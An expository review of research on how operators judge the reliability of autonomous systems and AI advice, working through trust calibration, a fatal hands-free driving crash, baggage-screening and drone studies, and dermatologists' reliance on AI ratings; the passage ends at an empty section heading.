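# Expertise and trust in autonomous systems: how operators judge reliability, and how to train them to recognise a system's limits

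## What does it mean to judge an autonomous system's trustworthiness well?

An autonomous system does a job such as driving a car, flying an aircraft or searching X-ray images of luggage with little moment-to-moment control by a person. Most such systems still have an operator who supervises the system, directs it or takes its advice, and who can step in. Part of the operator's job is to judge how well the system will do a particular task in particular conditions, and when a person should take over. Psychologists and engineers have studied that judgment for decades under the name "trust in automation", first in cockpits, ships and factories and more recently in cars and in decisions people make with AI advice. A common view is that experts judge better than novices. Testing this requires a standard for good judgment, and researchers have used several conflicting ones.

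On the night of 24 February 2024, a driver on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, was using BlueCruise to control the steering and speed of a Ford Mustang Mach-E. BlueCruise allows hands-free driving but still requires the driver to watch the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the drive in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). Ford had approved this stretch of highway for hands-free use, the weather was clear, and the road was dry and lit. At 74.7 mph the car hit a Honda that was stopped in the centre lane, killing the Honda's driver. Neither the Ford's driver nor the car had braked. In the last five seconds, the Ford's driver had looked at the road ahead for at most 0.4 seconds and at the console screen the rest of the time.

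Neither the weather nor the road suggested that the system would have trouble. But Ford had designed the cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, because at long range the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and braking suddenly for no reason disrupts surrounding traffic. The owner's manual gave general warnings about the cruise control but did not state this rule. The NTSB attributed the crash to distraction stemming from overreliance on the automation, and listed the system's failure to detect and respond to the Honda as a contributing cause. The overreliance is a reasonable inference, but the car's recorders held glances, speed and pedal positions, not what the driver believed about the system.

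### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Most later work takes its vocabulary from Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004), which defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Trustworthiness is how well the system will actually do a given task under given conditions, whatever anyone thinks of it. Reliance is the act of depending on the system, as the San Antonio driver did by looking away.

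Other researchers have defined trust as a willingness to take a risk, or as the risky act itself. Lee and See resist these definitions because they see trust as an attitude, and other factors also affect whether a person acts on it. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and operators' confidence in their own skill also affect whether they use it. Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in automated vehicles*, similarly describe trust as influencing reliance without determining it.

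People also depend on things they distrust. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students about explanations of electrical engineering from human experts and from AI. The students trusted the humans more but used the AI more. One thought the AI was "terrible at math" but still turned to it when stuck at two in the morning, and others feared looking foolish in front of a teaching assistant. Eight interviews about self-reported behaviour can show only that trust and use sometimes diverge, not how often they do.

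Trust can also be too high or too low for how trustworthy a system is. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let a faulty navigation system take it off course for 24 hours until it ran aground, and paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the controllers' benefit. These two errors in reliance are usually called misuse and disuse. More trust would have helped in the mills but done harm on the ship, so a high trust score is not evidence of good judgment. Walker and colleagues complain that some researchers still aim for as much trust as possible, whatever the technology.

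### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See argue that trust should fit the system, and they describe this fit with three terms. Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the system's actual capability. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the system or moment in time. With high functional specificity, an operator trusts each component or mode on its own merits instead of trusting the machine as a whole. With high temporal specificity, trust changes as conditions change from moment to moment.

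A hypothetical survey drone completes 98% of its missions in clear weather and 60% in heavy rain. Four in five missions take place in clear weather, so its overall success rate is 90.4% (0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.60). Before each mission, two operators each estimate the probability that the drone will succeed. Operator A always says 90%, while Operator B says 95% in clear weather and 65% in rain.

A standard way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score, the mean squared error of a probability forecast. If *f* is the forecast for a mission and *o* is the outcome, 1 for success and 0 for failure, the score is the average of (*f* − *o*)² over all missions. Zero is perfect, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. For Operator A, the expected score is

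0.904 × (0.90 − 1)² + 0.096 × (0.90 − 0)² ≈ 0.087.

For Operator B, the clear-weather missions contribute 0.98 × 0.05² + 0.02 × 0.95² = 0.0205, and the rainy ones contribute 0.60 × 0.35² + 0.40 × 0.65² = 0.2425. Weighting these by 0.8 and 0.2 gives about 0.065. The table adds an Operator C, who is too pessimistic in all weather, and a forecaster who knows the true rates.

| Forecaster | Clear weather | Heavy rain | Average forecast | Brier score |
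|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator A | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.087 |
| Operator B | 95% | 65% | 89% | 0.065 |
| Operator C | 80% | 50% | 74% | 0.092 |
| True rates known | 98% | 60% | 90.4% | 0.064 |

Operators A and B are both about right on average, and A is slightly closer, but B is a much better judge. Even someone who knew the rates perfectly would score 0.064, because nobody can tell which rainy missions will fail. A's error above that minimum is about nineteen times B's. Operator C separates rain from clear weather by the same 30 points as B, but does worse than A, who does not separate them at all. An operator with good resolution but poor calibration can therefore do worse than one who gives the same estimate in all conditions, if that estimate is at the right level.

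The difference matters when operators can choose whether to take over from the drone. Suppose a person flying by hand completes 80% of missions, whatever the weather. Operator A believes the drone always does better than that and never takes over, so 904 of 1,000 missions succeed. Operator B takes over when it rains, and 944 succeed.

In the drone example, specificity only requires the operator to change the estimate with the weather. The Mach-E driver needed more, because lane centring, cruise control and automatic emergency braking were separate functions with separate weaknesses. A driver could have been right to trust the steering on that road but wrong to expect the car to brake for a stopped vehicle. The emergency braking was switched on, but Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect such a system to respond to a stationary car at that speed and at night. Temporal specificity also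 mattered, because the cruise control's behaviour changed within a second or two of the car passing 65 mph, without any visible sign.

### System limits and the operational design domain

A system limit is a condition beyond which the system performs worse than the task requires, so it depends on the task as much as on the machine. A drone that succeeds on 60% of its flights in rain may be good enough for survey work, where a failed flight loses an hour and the crew can repeat it the next day, but not for carrying blood to a hospital.

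Engineers use the term "operational design domain" for the conditions in which a system is designed to work. For a driving system, these typically include types of road, speeds, weather and light. Ford's conditions for hands-free driving are a partial example. Ford allows it at up to 80 mph on highways with entrance and exit ramps, detailed maps, lanes within a set range of widths and no very tight curves. A system can still fail within its stated conditions, though an operator might reasonably assume that it works throughout them. Between 65 and 80 mph, the Mach-E's cruise control would not slow for a stopped car, even though those speeds were within Ford's stated conditions for hands-free driving.

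A system's performance can decline gradually around the edge of its domain instead of dropping suddenly. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, advise designers to ask whether a system degrades gracefully on inputs near or just outside its domain, and to report its accuracy for each condition instead of as a single figure. A warning when the system nears the edge would help, but they note that the edge can be hard to detect, and that checking whether a stated domain is correct remains an open research problem.

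Some limits come with cues that an operator can see in advance. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the driverless taxi company Waymo paused its service in the city on 18 November 2026, after several of its cars failed to get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams. Waymo said that it had been tracking the storm and had already reduced its fleet, according to *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026), an entry in the incident registry The Machine Record. The company had recognised that conditions were worsening and relied on its cars less, but not early enough to keep all of them out of the water. Anyone can see rain, whereas the San Antonio driver would have needed to know a design rule that was not in the manual.

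### Skill in the task and practice with the system

"Expert" can mean two things in this field. Domain expertise is skill in the task itself, such as flying, reading scans or screening baggage. System experience is practice with the particular automated system. A radiologist with twenty years of practice has no system experience on the day a hospital installs new detection software. A technician who has tested that software for years may know which images it gets wrong but be unable to read a scan.

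Domain expertise and experience with the system should help operators in different ways. Domain expertise lets them check an output against the evidence and see when it is wrong, while experience with the system lets them estimate how it will behave from how it has behaved before. A study that compares "experts" with "novices" without separating domain expertise from system experience cannot show which made the difference. Lee and See cite a 1996 experiment by Riley in which pilots trusted and relied on automation more than students did, and they attribute this to the pilots' familiarity with automation. But the pilots also knew how to fly, so their domain expertise could explain the difference too. The finding also shows that the pilots trusted automation more, not that their trust was better placed.

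Recent work has done little to distinguish expertise in a domain from expertise with AI. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how well people use AI advice. It classed the participants in 20 of them as novices and put those in the other two under a single heading, "Domain/AI Users". An earlier survey of 96 papers, *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023), found that eight laboratory studies had recruited experts and 29 had recruited students, sometimes for tasks that require training, such as baggage screening.

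Walker and colleagues argue that experience with a system should be measured by the range of situations an operator has met, not by hours or distance. Someone who has used lane keeping a hundred times on wide motorway bends is still inexperienced. The Mach-E in San Antonio, which the driver had bought new, had travelled 11,970 miles, but that figure is no guide to whether the car had ever before come up behind a stopped vehicle at 75 mph.

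### What studies measure

Experiments on trust in automation mainly measure how much people say they trust a system, how reliable they estimate it to be, how often they agree with it or rely on it, and how many of its failures they detect. These measures are not interchangeable, though researchers often treat them as if they were.

Trust ratings come from questionnaires or from a single question on a scale. They have no natural units. No success rate corresponds to 5 out of 7, so nobody can say whether that rating is too high. Wischnewski and colleagues found that researchers most often tested calibration by checking whether people rated a reliable system above an unreliable one. People who pass this test can distinguish the systems to some extent, but they may still overtrust both. Correlating ratings with actual reliability has a similar weakness, since a person whose trust changes too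 much when reliability changes can still produce a strong correlation. A single overall rating is weaker still, because calibration is a relation between trust and capability. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) notes that much research still relies on such a rating.

Agreement and reliance look more objective because they are acts. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) observes that researchers have used the number of times people follow an AI's predictions to measure both calibrated trust and appropriate reliance. Yet an operator who accepts everything from a system that is right 90% of the time will also be right 90% of the time, without having judged anything. Raees and Papangelis therefore want studies to report separately whether people accept correct advice and whether they reject incorrect advice. This is an improvement, but it tests judgment of each answer,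 and a person with domain expertise can judge answers while knowing nothing about the system's record.

Reliance that changes with conditions comes closer to showing that operators estimate a system's reliability well. If they take over from a drone in the rain and leave it alone in clear weather, they have evidently noticed a difference, but their choices don't show how large they think it is. If operators succeed 80% of the time under manual control, one who thinks the drone would succeed 65% of the time in rain and one who thinks it would succeed 10% of the time will both take over. Reliance also depends on how operators judge their own ability, and Wischnewski and colleagues point out that some people hand over a task just to reduce their workload.

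The measure most closely tied to safety is how many failures an operator detects. False alarms must be counted too, because an operator who constantly overrides the system will catch every failure. Detection also depends on attention. Someone who knows that a system fails on 2% of clear-weather missions can still miss a failure through complacency (checking less than the system's reliability warrants) or automation bias (acting on its output instead of checking for oneself). Attitude scales can be poor predictors of who will miss failures in these ways. Lee and See report an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people whose questionnaires marked them as prone to complacency detected 53.4% of failures, while those marked as less prone detected 18.7%. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a study of how people respond to AI reasoning, records error detection, agreement and reported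 trust separately for this reason.

An experimenter can show directly that one operator judges a system's reliability better than another only by asking both to estimate it in each condition and comparing their estimates with the true rates. A single overall estimate would have made Operators A and B look equally accurate. The comparison is straightforward in a laboratory, where the experimenter usually sets the rates. It is much harder on the road, because someone would have to find out how often the system correctly handles stopped cars at 75 mph before they could score a driver's estimate for that condition.

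## Do experienced operators judge autonomous systems better than novices?

Most studies comparing experienced operators with novices have measured how often they agree with an automated aid, how well they perform with it or how much they trust it, rather than how accurately they estimate its reliability. The studies also define experience differently. Their measures include a screening certificate, hours in a cockpit and people's own ratings of how much they know.

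### Agreement with an aid

The most informative comparison comes from airport security. Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019), in *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, tested 30 certified screeners and 31 students with no screening experience. Each person had 20 seconds to pass or reject each of 265 X-ray images, half of which showed a bag with a gun or a knife in it. Half the screeners and half the students worked alone. The others had a diagnostic aid, software that flags suspicious bags, and could set it to give no help, to put a red frame around the whole bag or to frame only the suspicious object. The researchers dropped one student for very poor performance, leaving 15 people in each of the four groups.

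The aid was right about 75% of the bags. It flagged every bag that contained a weapon. Its errors were either false alarms on harmless bags or "miscues", where it framed an innocent object in a bag that had a weapon somewhere else. Participants knew only that the aid might sometimes fail.

The screeners had worked as screeners for about 16 months on average. The screeners and students who had the aid practised with it on 32 images before the test, so the two groups differed mainly in domain expertise and much less in experience with the system. This is an advantage over Riley's comparison of pilots and students. But some screeners may have worked with something similar before, because the setting that framed individual objects resembled equipment in use at most international airports. The screeners were also about 19 years older than the students on average.

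As expected, the screeners were much better at finding weapons. The researchers measured this with *d′*, a statistic from signal detection theory that compares how often a person rejects bags with weapons and how often the same person rejects harmless ones:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*H* is the hit rate (how often the person rejects a bag when it contains a weapon), *F* is the false-alarm rate (how often the person rejects a bag when it is harmless), and *z* converts each rate into a position on the standard bell curve. Someone who guesses scores zero. Without the aid, the screeners averaged 2.29 and the students 1.15. With the aid, the students' average rose to 1.49, while the screeners' average hardly changed, at 2.33.

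The screeners also agreed with the aid more often than the students did. When it flagged a bag, the screeners rejected the bag 76% of the time, against 58% for the students. When it cleared a bag, they passed the bag 96% of the time, against 88%. Chavaillaz and colleagues had expected novices to follow the aid more because they had less skill of their own to rely on. The researchers inferred that experts can better estimate how well the aid performs, because the screeners' 76% rejection rate almost equals the aid's 75% reliability and their 96% pass rate is close to the 100% reliability of its all-clears.

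A simpler explanation is that the screeners saw the weapons themselves. Suppose 500 of 1,000 bags contain a weapon and the aid makes 250 errors. If the errors divide evenly, 125 are false alarms and 125 are miscues. The aid then flags 625 bags, 500 with weapons and 125 without, so 80% of the flagged bags contain a weapon and none of the cleared bags do. A screener who ignored the aid and judged every bag correctly would reject 80% of the flagged bags and pass all of the cleared ones. Those figures are very close to the ones the researchers took as a sign of good calibration.

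Real screeners miss some weapons, but the groups who worked without the aid show how far ordinary skill would take them. The paper reports each group's *d′* and its response bias *c*, which is higher when people are more reluctant to reject a bag. Together these give the hit and false-alarm rates:

*H* = Φ(*d′*/2 − *c*) and *F* = Φ(−*d′*/2 − *c*),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the unaided screeners (*d′* = 2.29, *c* = 0.43), *H* is about 76% and *F* about 6%. For the unaided students (*d′* = 1.15, *c* = 0.63), the rates are about 48% and 11%. If these people had judged the same bags while an aid they could not see was flagging 80% correctly, they would have "agreed" with its alerts at a rate of 0.8*H* + 0.2*F*, and with its all-clears at a rate of 1 − *F*.

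| | Screeners | Students | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with alerts, using the aid | 76% | 58% | 18 points |
| Expected agreement with alerts, without seeing the aid | 62% | 41% | 22 points |
| Agreed with all-clears, using the aid | 96% | 88% | 8 points |
| Expected agreement with all-clears, without seeing the aid | 94% | 89% | 6 points |

Without the aid, screeners and students would have differed by about as much as they did with it. The aid seems to have influenced both groups, because both rejected flagged bags more often than the unaided rates predict. But the increase was about 14 percentage points for the screeners and 17 for the students, which gives no reason to think that the screeners relied on the aid more. These estimates are rough because they rest on group averages, the bell-curve model and an assumed even split between the aid's two kinds of error. The observed agreement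 figures also leave out three screeners who kept the aid switched off throughout.

Operators do not judge well merely by agreeing with a system as often as it is correct. Someone who cannot read X-rays but knows that 80% of flagged bags contain a weapon will be right most often by rejecting every flagged bag, which gives 80% accuracy. Rejecting a random 80% of them gives only 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Agreeing with 80% of alerts makes sense only for someone who can tell which alerts are correct, and that takes skill at reading the images rather than an estimate of the aid's overall reliability.

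The screeners may still have had a better idea than the students of how reliable the aid was. Someone who usually finds the weapon can check the aid against the image and roughly count its errors, whereas a student who finds only half the weapons has much less to judge it by. Chavaillaz and colleagues did not ask participants how reliable they thought the aid was, though they suggest that future studies ask people how they estimate the system's reliability. Asking participants at the end how many of every hundred flagged bags contained a weapon would have tested the inference. The reported rate of agreement also does not separate correct alerts from false ones.

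### Responses to changes in quality

The bag-screening aid was equally reliable throughout. Operators in the field often face a harder problem, because a system that has been working well can get worse without warning. Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues simulated such changes in *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments* (2023). Participants directed four or eight drones over Houston after an imaginary tornado, to find survivors and deliver water, food or medical supplies. The software recommended flight paths, and its recommendations alternated between good and poor every three minutes. The poor ones could send a drone out of the search area or through smoke that could damage it. Nothing on the screen marked the changes, and the researchers had not told participants that the quality would vary.

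Participants flew four 12-minute missions and, when prompted every 30 seconds, rated their trust in the recommendations from 1 to 5. They could accept or reject a set of recommendations unread, or open each one and look at the path on the map. They checked 81% of the sets. After checking, they accepted good recommendations well over twice as often as poor ones, so they could evidently tell good routes from bad ones. Their trust ratings differed much less. In the first three minutes of a mission, the average rating was 2.98 when the recommendations were good and 2.66 when they were poor. At the end, only 15 of the 28 people in the analysis said they had noticed any difference in quality.

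This design could have shown whether experienced operators notice a change in quality sooner than novices, because Hartzler and colleagues controlled when the recommendations became worse and recorded each person's trust throughout. But they recruited whoever was available locally, and only five of the 28 participants had worked as a drone pilot or sensor operator. They found no significant difference between people with and without drone experience in task performance, such as the share of survivors found and supplies delivered. They did not compare the two groups' trust ratings or their responses to good and poor recommendations.

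The null result on performance is weak evidence too. With groups of five and 23, the test had a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 1.4 standard deviations, so it could have missed a substantial effect of experience. Finding survivors is also not a good measure of how well people judge a system, because an operator could ignore the recommendations, draw every route by hand and still find most of the survivors. The researchers also found no meaningful correlation between trust ratings and mission performance.

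### Experience and trust ratings

Trust questionnaires are the easiest way to compare experienced and inexperienced people, but their results are inconsistent. Riley's pilots trusted automation more than students did. In the baggage study, screeners and students who had the aid completed a 12-item questionnaire after the test and gave similar average ratings (4.27 and 3.95 on a scale from 1 to 7). The paper reports a *p*-value of 0.079 for the difference, although the means and standard deviations in its own table imply a value nearer 0.4. With 15 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

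Students who reported more trust in the aid on the same questionnaire also agreed with its alerts more often (*r* = 0.56). Among the screeners, trust and agreement were unrelated (*r* = −0.06). The screeners may have decided by looking at the bag and the students by how they felt about the aid, but correlations based on 15 students and 12 screeners are too imprecise to show that the groups differ. Chavaillaz and colleagues also argue that longer-serving screeners assess the aid's reliability better, because they rated it as more trustworthy. The correlation between length of service and trust was 0.27 and not statistically significant. Even a strong correlation would show only that longer-serving screeners trusted the aid more.

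In an online survey of 38 drone operators, those who had flown crewed aircraft for at least 100 hours rated drones as significantly less trustworthy than those with less crewed experience did (Grindley, Cherrett and colleagues, 2026, *Exploring the relationship between operator experience, propensity to trust automation*). The two groups did not differ in their general propensity to trust automation.

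Experienced pilots may have rated drones lower because they see weaknesses that others overlook, because they hold drones to the standards of crewed aviation, or because the two groups fly different drones. The survey cannot separate these possibilities, because it did not compare the ratings with any record of how the drones performed. Suppose the pilots' ratings amounted to a belief that a drone completes 75% of its missions, and the other operators' ratings to a belief that it completes 90%. The pilots would be too pessimistic about the hypothetical survey drone in the earlier example, which completes 90.4%, and nearly right about one that completes 70%. Grindley and colleagues recommend tailoring the design of drone systems to operators' experience to support calibration, but their results do not show which group, if either, needs correcting.

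The split also has little to do with experience of drones. All 38 people operated them, and someone with 90 hours in a light aircraft and ten years of drone work would count as having limited experience. The survey measured the effect of a related skill, flying crewed aircraft, which brings knowledge of weather, airspace and aircraft but not necessarily of how a particular drone behaves when it loses its satellite signal.

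People who say they know more about self-driving cars also trust them more. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025) showed 232 people, most of them young, short videos of a simulated self-driving car that explained its actions as it drove. Before the videos, participants rated their own knowledge and understanding of self-driving cars on three items and answered four questions about trust. The two scores correlated at *r* = 0.58, sharing about a third of their variance. People who rated their knowledge higher also had more confidence in the car's driving on average (*r* = 0.36).

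The study did not test what participants knew. A keen follower of technology news might score high on both questionnaires without being able to say when such a car is likely to fail, and the researchers mention a liking for new technology as a possible reason for the link. Participants also watched a screen as passengers and had no car to supervise.

The experiment can't be used to tell whose trust was more accurate, because the car always drove correctly and lawfully, and only its explanations varied. In some videos the car gave the wrong reason for what it was doing. In others it also misdescribed the action, such as by announcing a merge to the right while it was slowing for a pedestrian. Average confidence in its driving fell from 5.16 out of 10 with accurate explanations to 2.84 with the worst ones, even though the driving was identical. That drop may be reasonable, since a car that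 mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist might make a more serious mistake elsewhere. Higher ratings were more accurate for the driving in these videos, but someone who admired every self-driving car would also have given high ratings. To distinguish knowledge from enthusiasm, the researchers would have needed to include a car that sometimes drove badly and check whether the self-described experts lowered their ratings more than everyone else did.

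Experience was associated with higher trust in two of these comparisons, lower trust in one, and no clear difference in another. This mixture is consistent with experienced operators judging systems better, because people who judge well would trust good systems more than novices do and bad systems less. But the same mixture would appear if experience had nothing to do with accuracy and each group brought its own attitudes to the questionnaire.

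### Where the claim that experts calibrate faster comes from

Despite this thin evidence, some papers state as an established finding that experts calibrate their trust better than novices. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026), a recent example, describes a computer model in which simulated people and robots work together according to set rules. Its review of earlier research says that experts calibrate their trust faster than novices and are more sensitive to changes in reliability, and that novices' trust is more variable. It adds that operators with long experience of robots react less to single successes and failures but end up with trust that matches the robot's reliability more closely.

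Kalluri cites *Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams* (de Visser, Peeters and colleagues, 2020) for the statement about speed and sensitivity. This theoretical paper proposes a model of how people and robots come to trust each other over months or years. Its central idea is "relationship equity", a store of goodwill that grows with good experiences and shrinks with bad ones. The more goodwill a robot has built up, the less trust it may lose when it makes a mistake.

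de Visser and colleagues offer their model as a set of propositions for others to test, together with a research agenda. They deliberately leave open how to measure trust, because disciplines measure it in such different ways. A theory of this kind can suggest that experience ought to improve calibration, since every encounter gives people a chance to correct a wrong impression. It cannot show that experts correct theirs faster than novices. For that, someone has to measure both groups' trust repeatedly while a system's reliability is known.

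For the statement about long experience, Kalluri cites a 2016 article by Schaefer and colleagues that is, according to its title, a meta-analysis of factors influencing the development of trust in automation. A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies. If those studies recorded only how much people trusted a system, the pooled results can show whether experience goes with more or less trust, but not whether it goes with more accurate judgement. The article would support Kalluri's sentence only if enough of the studies had compared people's trust with the system's true reliability.

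The simulation provides no independent support either. The programmer assigned each simulated person a level of expertise, and the model's rules determine how that expertise affects trust. Kalluri checked the model's output against a different meta-analysis, by Hancock and colleagues (2021), using its correlation of 0.22 between expertise and trust in robots. This again concerns how much people trust robots, not how well they judge them. The simulated effects of expertise and tenure (the length of time a person has worked with robots) both fell outside the confidence interval for that figure. The paper also describes the 2021 meta-analysis inconsistently, once as 69 studies with 7,769 participants and once as 142 studies with 7,458, which is a reason to doubt its summaries of other people's work.

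The model's results do illustrate why the distinction matters. In one scenario, the simulated people gave an unreliable robot an average trust score of 73 out of 100, although only 33% of tasks succeeded. They trusted it too much, with a gap of 33 points between their trust and the robot's actual capability. In another scenario, trust averaged 38 although 64% of tasks succeeded. People trusted the robot too little, and the gap was 52 points.

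The baggage study shows another way the claim gets repeated. In their introduction, Chavaillaz and colleagues write that experts can calibrate their trust because they have enough experience with the technology, citing a 2013 article by Hoffman and colleagues. But the screeners were mostly experienced in looking at X-ray images, and those given the experimental aid had practised with it on only 32 images. In their abstract, Chavaillaz and colleagues still explain how the screeners used the aid by assuming that experts should be better at assessing its reliability. That assumption is about people who know a system well, and these screeners had barely used the aid. A reader who sees only the abstract could easily mistake the assumption for one of the experiment's results.

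### What these comparisons establish

The table lists what each group of researchers compared and what they found.

| Study | Kind of expertise | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chavaillaz and colleagues | Domain expertise: certified screeners and students | Agreement with a 75%-reliable aid | Screeners agreed more: 76% and 58% on alerts, 96% and 88% on all-clears |
| Chavaillaz and colleagues | The same | Trust questionnaire, 1 to 7 | No significant difference: 4.27 and 3.95 |
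| Hartzler and colleagues | Previous work with drones: 5 of 28 people | Survivors found and supplies delivered | No significant difference |
| Grindley and colleagues | Crewed flight, at least 100 hours or fewer, among 38 drone operators | Rating of drones' trustworthiness | Lower with more crewed flight |
| Kaufman and colleagues | Self-rated knowledge of self-driving cars, 232 people | Trust before watching the videos | Higher with more self-rated knowledge: *r* = 0.58 |

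None of the researchers compared people's estimates of a system's reliability with its true reliability. Nor did they group people by how much practice they had with the system they were judging, although that is the kind of experience most likely to teach someone how often it fails. It is plausible that experienced operators judge autonomous systems better than novices, but these studies neither prove nor refute it, since they were mostly small and measured other things.

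These results support a narrower claim, that people who are good at a task remain good at it when they have an imperfect aid. Students with the baggage aid were far worse at finding weapons than screeners without it. This gives airports a strong reason to choose trained screeners to work with such an aid, whether or not the screeners can say how often it is wrong.

How far this advantage extends depends on whether the operator can check the system's work in time. A screener can check the image of the bag, which contains all the evidence. A skilled driver can see a stopped car ahead, but driving skill alone would not reveal that Ford designed the Mach-E's cruise control not to slow for stopped cars at high speed.

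## Do professionals judge AI advice better than non-specialists?

In medical studies so far, expertise seems mainly to make doctors accept less AI advice, whether it is right or wrong. There is little evidence that it helps them tell good advice from bad, even though an experienced doctor, like a baggage screener, should be well placed to catch an AI system's mistakes. When the system suggests a diagnosis, the doctor can usually check it against the same scan or photograph.

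*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 studies of health professionals using AI advice, mostly for diagnosis. Expertise was the most studied factor, examined in 34 studies. Researchers usually defined it by years of practice or level of training, so the "non-experts" were junior or less specialised clinicians rather than lay people.

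| What researchers compared | Studies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How much AI advice improved performance | 17 | Similar gains in 9, larger for non-experts in 6, larger for experts in 2 |
| How often clinicians followed the advice | 10 | Experts followed it less in 5, no clear link in 5 |
| Attitudes to the AI | 5 | Experts trusted it less or found it less helpful in 4, no link in 1 |

The review's discussion gives the total for performance as 16, but its own counts add up to 17.

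The performance results don't show who judged the advice better. A specialist who is right 90% of the time can gain at most ten percentage points from advice, while a trainee who is right 60% of the time can gain up to forty. The trainee could easily improve more even if both were equally good at spotting the AI's errors.

Lower acceptance of AI advice is just as ambiguous, because experts might be rejecting only the incorrect advice or discounting all of it. Jackson and colleagues cite two studies in which experts were less likely than non-experts to follow incorrect advice, but in at least one of them the experts also agreed with the AI less often overall.

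Jackson and colleagues suggest that clinicians' trust may be "naturally appropriate" for groups as a whole. Experienced clinicians usually perform better unaided than less experienced ones, so they have less to gain from the AI, and they also trust it less. This reasoning works only if the experienced clinicians are at least about as accurate as the AI. Jackson and colleagues also acknowledge that individual clinicians often could not tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones.

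Only one of the 45 studies followed clinicians' use of an AI over time, and none tested the effect of giving them feedback on their performance. The review is therefore mostly about skill in medicine, and offers little evidence on what doctors learn from using a particular system for a long time.

### Separating right advice from wrong advice

In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) tested 223 dermatologists and counted their responses to right and wrong advice separately, as Raees and Papangelis recommend. For each of 24 images of skin lesions, the doctors rated the lesion from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant), saw the AI's rating and could then revise their own. The researchers had told them that the AI was about 80% accurate. It was right on 19 of the 24 images, and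 the researchers chose its five errors at random.

In 1,384 cases, a doctor was wrong at first and the AI was right. The doctor switched to the correct answer in 139 of them, or 10%. In another 569 cases, the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong. The doctor kept the correct answer in 487 of them, or 86%.

The 86% alone is not evidence of good judgement, because a doctor who ignored the AI completely would have scored 100% on that measure and 0% on the other. To show that they can tell good advice from bad, doctors must give way more often when the AI is right than when it is wrong.

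These dermatologists did not defer to the AI more often when it was right. When they disagreed with it, they deferred in 10% of the cases where it was right and 14% of the cases where it was wrong, or about 11% overall. A doctor who deferred in a random 11% of disagreements would have accepted 11% of the correct advice and resisted 89% of the wrong advice, slightly better than the real doctors' 10% and 86%.

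The scoring rule may have made the doctors look worse than they were. Küper and colleagues counted any rating from 41 to 60 as wrong, whatever the lesion was. A doctor who moved from 65 to 58 on a malignant lesion was counted as abandoning a correct answer, while one who moved from 20 to 55 got no credit for moving towards a correct one. When the researchers measured how far doctors moved towards the AI's rating, they found that doctors moved slightly further towards correct advice than towards incorrect advice. The doctors may have had some ability to tell the two apart, but the difference was very small.

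Whether it pays to resist advice depends on how often the AI is right when it and the doctor disagree. Let *p* be that share, *a* the rate at which the doctor accepts correct advice in these disagreements, and *b* the rate at which the doctor accepts wrong advice. The average gain in correct answers per disagreement is

*pa* − (1 − *p*)*b*.

Among the dermatologists, *p* was 0.71, *a* was 0.10 and *b* was 0.14, for a gain of about three correct answers per 100 disagreements. Accepting all the advice would have gained 42 (71 − 29), and ignoring all of it would have gained nothing. If the AI had been right in only 29% of the disagreements, accepting everything would have lost 42 correct answers and ignoring everything would have lost none. A doctor who ignored all the advice would then have seemed wise, despite being no better at judging it.

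The dermatologists were right on 64% of the images before they saw the AI's ratings and on 65% afterwards. They would have been right on 79% if they had always followed the AI, so by the experiment's measure they trusted it too little. This doesn't show that dermatologists should always defer to such a system in a clinic, where missing a cancer usually does more harm than a needless biopsy and the doctor can examine the patient.

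More experienced doctors reported trusting the AI less, and because of this they accepted correct advice less often and resisted wrong advice more often. This is what we would expect if experience makes people less willing to accept advice but no better at judging it. The effect was small, with each additional year of practice shifting each rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point through lower trust.

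Experienced dermatologists did not have better unaided results to justify their scepticism. Those with more than five years' experience were right on 64.1% of images before seeing the AI's advice, against 63.5% for the rest, and both groups improved by about one percentage point with it. This counts against the idea that clinicians naturally trust AI to the right degree, because the experienced doctors had as much to gain from it as their juniors. The small difference in accuracy also suggests that years of practice are a poor measure of skill at this task, which limits what the experiment can show about expertise.

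### Experts and non-experts in Barrett's oesophagus

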